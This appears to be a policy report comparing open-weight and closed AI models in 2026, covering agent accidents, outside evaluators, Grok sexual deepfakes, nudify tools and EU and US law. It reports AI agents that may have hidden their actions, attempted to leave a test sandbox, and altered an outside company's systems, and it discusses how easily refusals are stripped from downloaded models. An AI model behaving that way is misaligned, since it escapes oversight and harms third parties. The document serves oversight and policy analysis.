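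Open weights helped Hugging Face repair the damage from the accident it suffered. After closed models blocked its requests, it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Willison considers the case the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to defend. Hugging Face added that this was no argument against safeguards on closed models. METR ran into similar blocks when it investigated the accident with GPT-5.6 Sol, until OpenAI turned them off. The developer of a closed model can therefore solve the problem by approving trusted defenders before they need the model.

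### Outside evaluators inside closed companies

When a company keeps a model's weights and records private, the public depends largely on the company's account of an accident. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to government examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

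In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face accident shows how much such terms matter. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. The agreed scope covered seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents hid their actions. It excluded the questions a regulator or a victim would probably ask first: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its repairs were adequate and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

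OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. Such a statement lets readers know whether a redaction matters without revealing what the company removed.

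METR's findings also depended on which records OpenAI provided. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of agents' work, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much larger set, and METR substantially revised its account. If METR had been limited to the two-day visit originally planned, it would have published a poorer report.

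METR took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR also acknowledged that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This concern affected some of its wording and redactions, though METR stands by its conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate Claude's accidents was broader in some respects. It allowed employees to share confidential information and ran for eight weeks at first, with extensions if both sides agreed.

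### What outsiders can check with the weights

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders run checks that embedded evaluators may not be able to do. Frontier Security did not need Moonshot's permission to test K3, and Moonshot could not redact its findings. Other researchers can repeat the test in a properly configured sandbox and see whether K3 still tries to leave, which could settle much of the dispute between Frontier Security and the UK AI Security Institute.

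METR could not do this with OpenAI's research model. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the accident and said that even its own researchers could not use it. METR therefore had to work from records and could not change the instructions to see whether the main model behaved differently. Cutting off access reduced the danger of another accident but made the first one harder to explain. A developer could reduce this conflict by letting a few investigators run such a model in a well-isolated system.

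The weights, however, do not contain all the evidence about an accident, such as the agents' messages, the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June or the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. An open-weight developer could have similar accidents in its own laboratory, and nobody who downloaded the finished model would find out. Such a developer can also invite embedded evaluators, but it would need to do so before publishing the weights, while their findings could still change its decision to release them.

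## Sexual deepfakes from Grok and from downloadable image models

Unlike the agent accidents of 2026, sexual deepfakes are made on purpose. They are realistic fake images, videos or recordings that show a real person naked or in a sexual act, usually without that person's consent. Users have made them in large numbers both with Grok, a closed chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and with image models that anyone can download. Both forms of release have led to the same harm, so it is possible to compare how well people could stop it in each case.

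### What Grok's users made

On 29 December 2025, Musk's social network X gave users a feature that altered photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users only had to type a short request such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reports. Grok then posted the result publicly on X.

Musk shared a Grok image of an undressed woman on a rocket around the same time. Qiwei (2026) cites figures showing that users asked Grok for roughly 311,000 images in the week before the post and 4.4 million in the week after. The new feature arrived in the same few days, so the post cannot explain the whole increase.

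The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. With the help of AI, its researchers classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised.

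In a sample this large, chance could make the estimate of 3 million too high or too low by only about 1 percent. The estimate for children depends on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it a fifth too high or too low.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more to interpreting CCDH's estimate than the sampling does. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* says CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the images may therefore show consenting users or invented people, and not all were illegal. A separate New York Times count supports the general scale. It found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women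 in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, while CCDH estimated almost 2 million in 11 days.

### xAI's restrictions

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, but they could still use it to undress strangers in images. On 14 January, 16 days after the feature had appeared, X added technical limits on editing real people's clothes. CCDH's estimate works out at about 270,000 sexualised images a day, so even a short delay let users make hundreds of thousands more.

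Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people after X restricted the feature on its own site. In mid-January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found such deepfakes on Grok's website in June. The company removed them only after journalists asked about them. CCDH's count ended at about the time of the first restriction, so it cannot show how much the restrictions reduced the number of new images.

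xAI could have used better safeguards from the start. OpenAI and Google block requests to show a real person naked, although users can sometimes get around the blocks, as Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, points out. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put the number of Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

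### What regulators did

Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) notes that some bans ended after safety measures were introduced.

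xAI's main restriction came two days after Ofcom opened its case. Ofcom welcomed it but kept investigating, and the UK's privacy regulator started its own inquiry, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* describes. Neither regulator had made any finding against X by then. The company changed its service while it faced public anger, national bans and the threat of large fines all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

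The company that ran Grok was known, but the law did not cover everything it did. In February Ofcom said that its investigation could not include xAI, because the Online Safety Act limits its power over images made by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom could investigate only whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on its network. X blamed users for what they asked Grok to do, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*.

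Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw their services, or internet providers to block the site.

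During the investigation, Ofcom found a separate fault that sometimes let users see pornography on X without an age check. X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it.

*EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that the European Union also opened investigations into X under its privacy law and its law on large online platforms, the Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026, eleven months after the images appeared.

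### How people adapted open image models

Open image models had been producing the same kind of material for years. Early versions of one such model, Stable Diffusion, were trained on pictures from LAION-5B, a public list of links to almost six billion captioned pictures. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 3,226 entries in the list as suspected child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them.

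LAION, the German non-profit that had compiled the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024. Neither step changed the models that developers had already trained on the original list and users had already downloaded. Cleaner training data would have been only a partial remedy, because a model can combine what it learns from ordinary pictures of children with what it learns from adult pornography. Someone can also train an image model on the missing material afterwards, as with filtered language models.

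Fine-tuning an image model to depict a particular person is now easy. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made for this purpose. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since the site's launch in November 2022. About 96 percent of the variants depicted women, from celebrities to women with small Instagram followings.

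Many of these variants are LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a larger model produces. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The developer of the larger model has no part in this and usually does not know about it.

Downloads are a poor measure of misuse, since someone who downloads a variant might use it to make thousands of images or none. The study could not count variants that people kept on their own computers or shared privately, so the true number of variants is probably higher. Some of the 35,000 variants it counted may have had harmless uses, though many had descriptions or tags that suggested sexual uses.

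The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These figures cannot be split between open and closed models because a finished video rarely shows which model made it. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but a change this large almost certainly reflects a real rise.

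### Payment firms and Civitai

Civitai's terms already prohibited non-consensual sexual content, but the Oxford researchers found loopholes and weak enforcement. In May 2025, the site banned all models designed to depict real people, but only after pressure from payment processors put its income at risk.

The payment firms had succeeded without any new law, after Civitai's own rules had failed. But users had kept copies of the banned models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that people had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

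This is about one-seventh of the number that the Oxford study counted. The two figures come from different searches, and other copies may have gone to private groups. Still, the figures suggest that the ban made most of the models harder to find in public without removing them from circulation. The ban may also have deterred people who were only browsing Civitai.

Hugging Face is less exposed to this kind of pressure because most of its business has nothing to do with image generation. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Transformer sent the company links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, including teenagers. Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all.

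### Tools that run on Hugging Face's computers

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small web applications that let visitors try a model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study by two researchers at the non-profit AI Forensics, examined some of the most popular Spaces in June 2026, using a language model to read the code of nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3 percent checked their output, and none checked users' requests. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models undressed the person in an artificial photograph when the researchers asked in a single plain sentence.

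The researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people wanted from such tools. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week, people sent them 1,081 different requests, 73 percent of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 6.7 percent targeted a child. Only 3.6 percent of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

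Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73 percent a minimum because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. The figure could also be too high, since someone who got an error message might have tried again in different words. They could not tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. The experiment is still good evidence that a large part of the demand for these free tools is abusive.

The models in these Spaces have open weights, but Hugging Face supplies the computers, so it has much the same power over them as xAI has over Grok. It can filter requests, block users or switch a Space off. Two days after the AI Forensics study appeared, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive about the study's findings.

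In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul propose that Hugging Face screen its Spaces automatically. Their test would check whether the person in the original photograph is still recognisable in the explicit result, because checking only for explicit images would also catch legal, consensual uses. Such screening would mainly stop people who lack the equipment or skill to run a model at home. Downloadable models are harder to screen because a host would have to generate illegal images to test for some of the worst abilities. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) suggests examining a model's weights and internal processing for signs that someone fine-tuned it on such images, but this method still needs to be tested in controlled experiments.

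### Nudify sites and the companies they depend on

Other people use "nudify" sites, commercial services that digitally undress the person in an uploaded photograph. Anyone can build such a site on an open model without asking the model's developer. The Next Web points out that banning one service leaves the underlying model available to others. But the sites need other companies to bring them customers and keep them online.

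App stores seem to have had some success in keeping out nudify apps. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in Apple's and Google's stores that were specifically for making nude images. But Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that nudify tools often have apps in those stores. Both findings could be right if some apps present themselves as ordinary photo editors.

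Search engines and advertising platforms have been weaker barriers. Offlimits found that a simple Google search produced lists of nudify sites. Google had promised in 2024 to remove or bury such links, but Danish researchers cited by The Fuller Project concluded that it had not. Meta blocks searches for terms such as "nudify" and has sued one provider, according to AlgorithmWatch. Indicator still found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram in the months after 10 September 2025. Five of the ten leading nudify sites used the internet company Cloudflare, and six let users log in with a Google account.

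Those ten sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier, despite pressure on the companies around them.

Three "nudify" sites that had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australians withdrew from Australia after an official warning, according to Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025). MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) reports that Italy's privacy regulator banned a large site called Clothoff from processing Italians' personal data. Such measures by a single country protect some potential victims, but a site can still serve people elsewhere, including those who upload photographs of Australians or Italians.

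### Laws against the tools and the images

On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers both tools built for the purpose and general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

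*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten largest nudify sites were still online in the EU that afternoon. The one that appeared to have gone was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the result fits the finding in *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. Enforcement inside the EU also has gaps. A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban (*EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

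For open models, the ban puts most of the responsibility on whoever adapts them. Köver explains that someone who removes a model's safeguards is responsible for the result as if it were a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making the original developers liable for every possible misuse would discourage research and leave the market to a few large companies. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, thinks the ban could apply to someone who makes a LoRA for undressing people, but considers it unclear whether it covers merely distributing a model's weights. If it does not, a hosting site might be free to keep offering the models that nudify services depend on.

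The UK has created offences of making or supplying nudify tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them. Other laws apply to the person who makes or keeps an image, and Bailie's *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026) compares these across several countries. In England and Wales, it is an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to make one. In South Korea, creating one carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one carries up to three.

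Like fraud laws, these laws apply no matter which model the offender used, including one run at home. But police may learn about the images only when the offender shares them or a victim comes forward.

Rules on removing images also apply equally to open and closed models. Shultz and colleagues note that American and British rules now require platforms to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, but the EU has no fixed deadline. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 affected, 46 of them women. Fake sexual images of eight members were still online. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages on domains that had been taken down. Removal limits how far an image spreads, but it comes after the harm has started and often depends on victims finding the images themselves.

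### How the two cases compare

Keeping Grok's weights private did not prevent the abuse. Grok produced millions of sexualised images in 11 days because its operator had released an editing tool with poor safeguards and connected it to a large social network. Users needed no skill or special equipment, and the images appeared where the victims and their acquaintances could see them. For this harm, the operator's conduct mattered more at first than whether the weights were public.

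The form of release mattered more once people tried to stop the deepfakes. xAI restricted the tool on X in a little over two weeks, and users could not go back to the earlier version. Civitai took about two and a half years to ban models of real people, and its users then uploaded thousands of them elsewhere. A regulator trying to remove every copy would have had to find thousands of people in many countries.

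The closed service's advantage depended on outside pressure. xAI could have restricted Grok from the first day but did so only when regulators and governments intervened. By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had penalised X over the images. The case therefore shows that regulators and governments can make an identifiable operator change its service quickly, but not that they will hold it accountable for the harm already done.

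Much of the difference also comes from who runs the model, which does not always depend on who holds the weights. If an open model runs on Hugging Face, an identifiable company can add filters or shut it down, but if it runs on an anonymous site abroad, a regulator may be unable to reach anyone responsible. The same would be true if the site secretly used a closed model. Publishing the weights makes such sites much easier to set up, because nobody can cut off their access to the model.

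The available figures cannot show which form of release has caused more harm. CCDH estimated the number of images, the Oxford study counted downloads, and Indicator counted visits. None of these can be converted into a number of victims.

They also don't show how many people moved to other tools when X restricted Grok or Civitai banned its models. According to an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, the ten leading nudify sites drew over 38 million visits in October 2026, nearly four times the minimum that Indicator had given for its ten sites a year earlier. Some of the increase could come from former Grok users, but Agora and Indicator used different lists of sites and may have measured traffic differently. To measure the movement, researchers would need to follow the same users or sites before and after a restriction.

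## European and American law on open and closed models

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which includes the ban on AI tools for making sexual deepfakes, also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. For the most capable of these models, the duties are the same whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The US government began a voluntary review of advanced models in 2026, but the review apparently excludes open-weight models.

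### Duties under the EU's AI Act

A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on these models, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, images or video. The developer that puts a model on the EU market under its own name is the model's "provider", wherever the developer is based and whether or not it charges for the model. If a developer uploads a model's weights to a public site, the developer is the provider, not the site.

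Article 53 of the Act requires providers to document their models, obey copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these requirements unless the models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
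|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

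The EU relaxes some documentation requirements for open models, partly because a published model is already fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data, so developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the relief. To qualify, a model's licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer cannot charge for it. The Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. A developer may still check who is downloading the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, and may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

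Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be long before it decides whether to release the weights. It can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by citing its safeguards. Developers of classified models therefore have the same duties whether or not they release the weights, and however good their safeguards are.

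Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that speed, the chips would have performed about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. Real training runs are much slower, so the model was probably below the EU threshold. If so, EU law did not require the worst-case test that OpenAI ran, unless the model counted as one of the most advanced on other grounds.

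The definition of systemic risk also changes as AI improves. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the model wrote exploits almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview had four months earlier, but stronger closed models were already on sale. Z.ai could have argued that GLM-5.3 was no longer among the most advanced models. It would have had to prove this, and the Commission might have rejected the argument. If the Commission had agreed, an open model could have escaped duties that applied to an equally dangerous closed model a few months before. Marginal risk has the same weakness, because its baseline also rises with every release.

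### Performing the duties after release

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission expects developers to keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model is in use. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

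An open-weight developer can still evaluate its model after release because it keeps a copy. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks developers to consider, as far as they reasonably can, what other software people may combine with the model and how much computing power those people will have. Some users will predictably train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so a serious evaluation should include a worst-case fine-tuning test. Requiring such tests would change current practice considerably, because few open-weight developers report running them.

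The duty to reduce risks is much harder to meet after an open-weight model is published, because the developer can no longer correct or withdraw every copy. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release. It therefore encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. This is realistic, but it requires developers to judge before publication whether the risk will remain acceptable for years.

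Developers can report only the incidents they know about. Anthropic discovered several of Claude's accidents by searching its own records, whereas an open-weight developer learns about most accidents only if a user, victim or journalist reports them. Both can obey the law by reporting everything they know, so regulators who compared the number of reports would see more incidents from closed models even if open models caused just as many.

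The security duty mainly protects the weights from theft, so most of it ends when the developer publishes them, and the Code lets developers stop the security measures then. The Code also exempts from these measures any model that is less capable than one the public can already download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from such a model, but it means one company's open release can reduce the security required of another company's closed model.

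### People who alter a model

According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

For gpt-oss-120b, a third would be about 700,000 chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 34 chip-hours to retrain their much smaller filtered models on dangerous biology. Even if the same attack took 20 times as many chip-hours on gpt-oss-120b, it would use about a thousandth of the threshold. Removing refusals usually takes less work than teaching a model new facts. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and shares the result will therefore almost never count as a provider under this rule of thumb, even if the change makes the model much more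 dangerous.

The Commission's broader principle could support a stricter reading, because removing safeguards may significantly change a model's systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The separate ban on sexual deepfake tools is stricter about removing safeguards, since it makes people who remove them from a model responsible for the result.

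The Commission justifies its threshold partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This suggests that a developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes, such as removing refusals, and should include them in its own assessment. If the Commission applies the Act this way, the developer that published the weights will remain responsible for assessing common forms of tampering.

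A closed developer may also be responsible for changes that its customers make by fine-tuning its model through an API. In such cases, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified the model, and the developer keeps that control.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, and require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or recall under these powers by early December 2026, so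 it is not yet clear how strictly it will treat open-weight developers.

A recall could end access to a closed model, but it would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A fine could still punish a developer for releasing a model without proper tests, and might make other developers more careful.

Foreign developers can avoid some of these duties by clearly barring others from distributing or using their models in the EU. If another company then builds a product on such a model and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. It would be responsible for a model it did not train, probably without the original developer's records. This gives European companies a reason to choose models whose developers accept the duties.

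California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also covers both open and closed models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report their risk assessments when they release a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law mainly requires disclosure and gives the state no power to block a release, so an open-weight developer can comply almost as easily as a closed one, though it is harder for the open-weight developer to learn about incidents. The revenue threshold could exclude a start-up that publishes a very capable model, since giving away weights earns little money.

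### The American review of advanced models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered several departments to develop a classified way of testing AI models' hacking abilities and to decide which models should count as "covered frontier models". Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that they had 60 days to do this. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order, almost certainly before the tests were ready.

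By August the US government had a voluntary safety review for advanced models. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), little is publicly known about the review, but it apparently excludes open-weight models. That would leave out Chinese models that many American companies use, as well as models from Meta and the American start-up Reflection AI. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or other government action.

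The exclusion fits a policy the White House had already adopted. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). After the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026, however, some officials wanted to restrict Chinese models because of the distillation accusations. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, the measures the government was reportedly considering included a trade restriction on Moonshot and an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

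Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned against such measures, and MacCarthy thinks their success partly explains the exclusion. MacCarthy agrees with them that a general ban on open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify exempting the models from safety reviews, which are much milder than a ban.

Under the exclusion, the government checks the models it can most easily withdraw, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but not the ones it cannot recall. An early warning would be more useful for those models.

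### Whether testing should depend on the release decision

MacCarthy argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they make "a separate business decision" to publish the weights. In this view, the duty comes from the risks of a model's ordinary use, which are similar for open and closed models. Agents based on either kind can misunderstand instructions or leave a test environment, as several did in 2026.

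Meta's Muse Spark models are MacCarthy's best example. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, altered an outside company's internal systems during a test. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after it had begun selling access to the model. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. A rule that required review only for closed models would exempt 1.2 for a reason unrelated to the fault in 1.1, and could encourage developers to avoid review by promising to publish their weights.

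Critics often object that safety requirements for open-weight models are pointless because users can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Reviewers might approve a model that refuses dangerous requests, while criminals use a version without the safeguards. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but the example does not show whether its method would have worked.

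MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models through distillation or fine-tuning. But distillation produces another model, often a weaker one, and leaves the original unchanged. It also requires many requests, which the developer may notice. Customers must fine-tune a closed model on the developer's service, where the developer can inspect the training examples or end their access. The developer can do neither when someone retrains a downloaded model. This part of the reply therefore shows only that closed models' safeguards can fail too, and leaves the objection largely unanswered.

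MacCarthy argues more convincingly that safeguards are worth having even if some people can remove them. Honest users have little reason to remove them, so safeguards in the published version could prevent many accidents like Muse Spark's.

The objection also leaves out worst-case tests, which measure what a model can do without its safeguards. The easier those safeguards are to remove, the more a developer needs such a test before release. This need for testing supports MacCarthy's main conclusion better than the comparison with closed models does.

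It does not support setting the same limit for open and closed models, however, because only the developer of a closed model can rely on monitoring and account bans. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Hedlin predicts that open-weight models will need different safety rules because users can alter them and developers cannot recall them. The duty to test can apply whether or not a developer releases the weights, but the level of capability that is safe to release depends on that decision.

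MacCarthy also wants a ban on dangerous models that fail their tests. A government could stop the developer from publishing such a model, but the ban would be much harder to enforce if the weights were already public or the developer were in another country.

### Export controls

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring export licences for the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not apply to published weights, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer, but not to publish it for everyone. The department thought that the benefits of publishing such models "currently outweigh the risks", according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. It began withdrawing the whole rule in May 2025.

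The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further, because they covered access to the models as well as their weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign person use either model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export law that raises legal questions. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Anthropic cooperated with the government instead of challenging the controls in court, so the case produced no ruling on whether they were lawful.

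Much of the harm fell on Anthropic's customers, because the company could not tell Americans from foreigners and had to cut off everyone. It later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect information about users' citizenship. The shutdown benefited Z.ai. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run on their own machines. Z.ai must have built the model long before, but the shutdown gave foreign companies a good reason to prefer it. Controls on closed models can therefore push users towards open models, which no government can switch off.

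Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the government lifted the controls because they were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The claim about similar capabilities was only partly true of hacking, since Mythos Preview had ranked well ahead of its competitors at exploiting flaws on Epoch AI's index. But Cody's argument will be stronger if open-weight models continue to catch up within months.

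Export controls can do little about weights already on the internet. They normally rely on physical goods, which officials can count and trace by serial number, as R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. Just Security expects controls on open-source models to be porous and recommends instead choosing a form of release that suits each model's risks. But Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that such controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because users need them to run the largest models and they are much harder to copy than a file.

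A law that required a licence to publish weights would apply at a more useful time, before release, but American courts might object. They have often treated computer code as speech, and the US Constitution makes it very difficult for the government to stop people from publishing it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech either way. A duty to test a model and report the results would probably face less resistance in court than a power to forbid publication.

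### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. MacCarthy thinks the US government could enforce one through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This would make it harder to download a banned model or rent machines to run it.

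How well rules for cloud companies would work depends largely on the size of the model. Kimi K3 needs so many chips that most people would have to rent them. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the world's computing capacity, which would give American rules wide reach. But someone could run a smaller model such as gpt-oss-120b on their own chip, without a cloud company.

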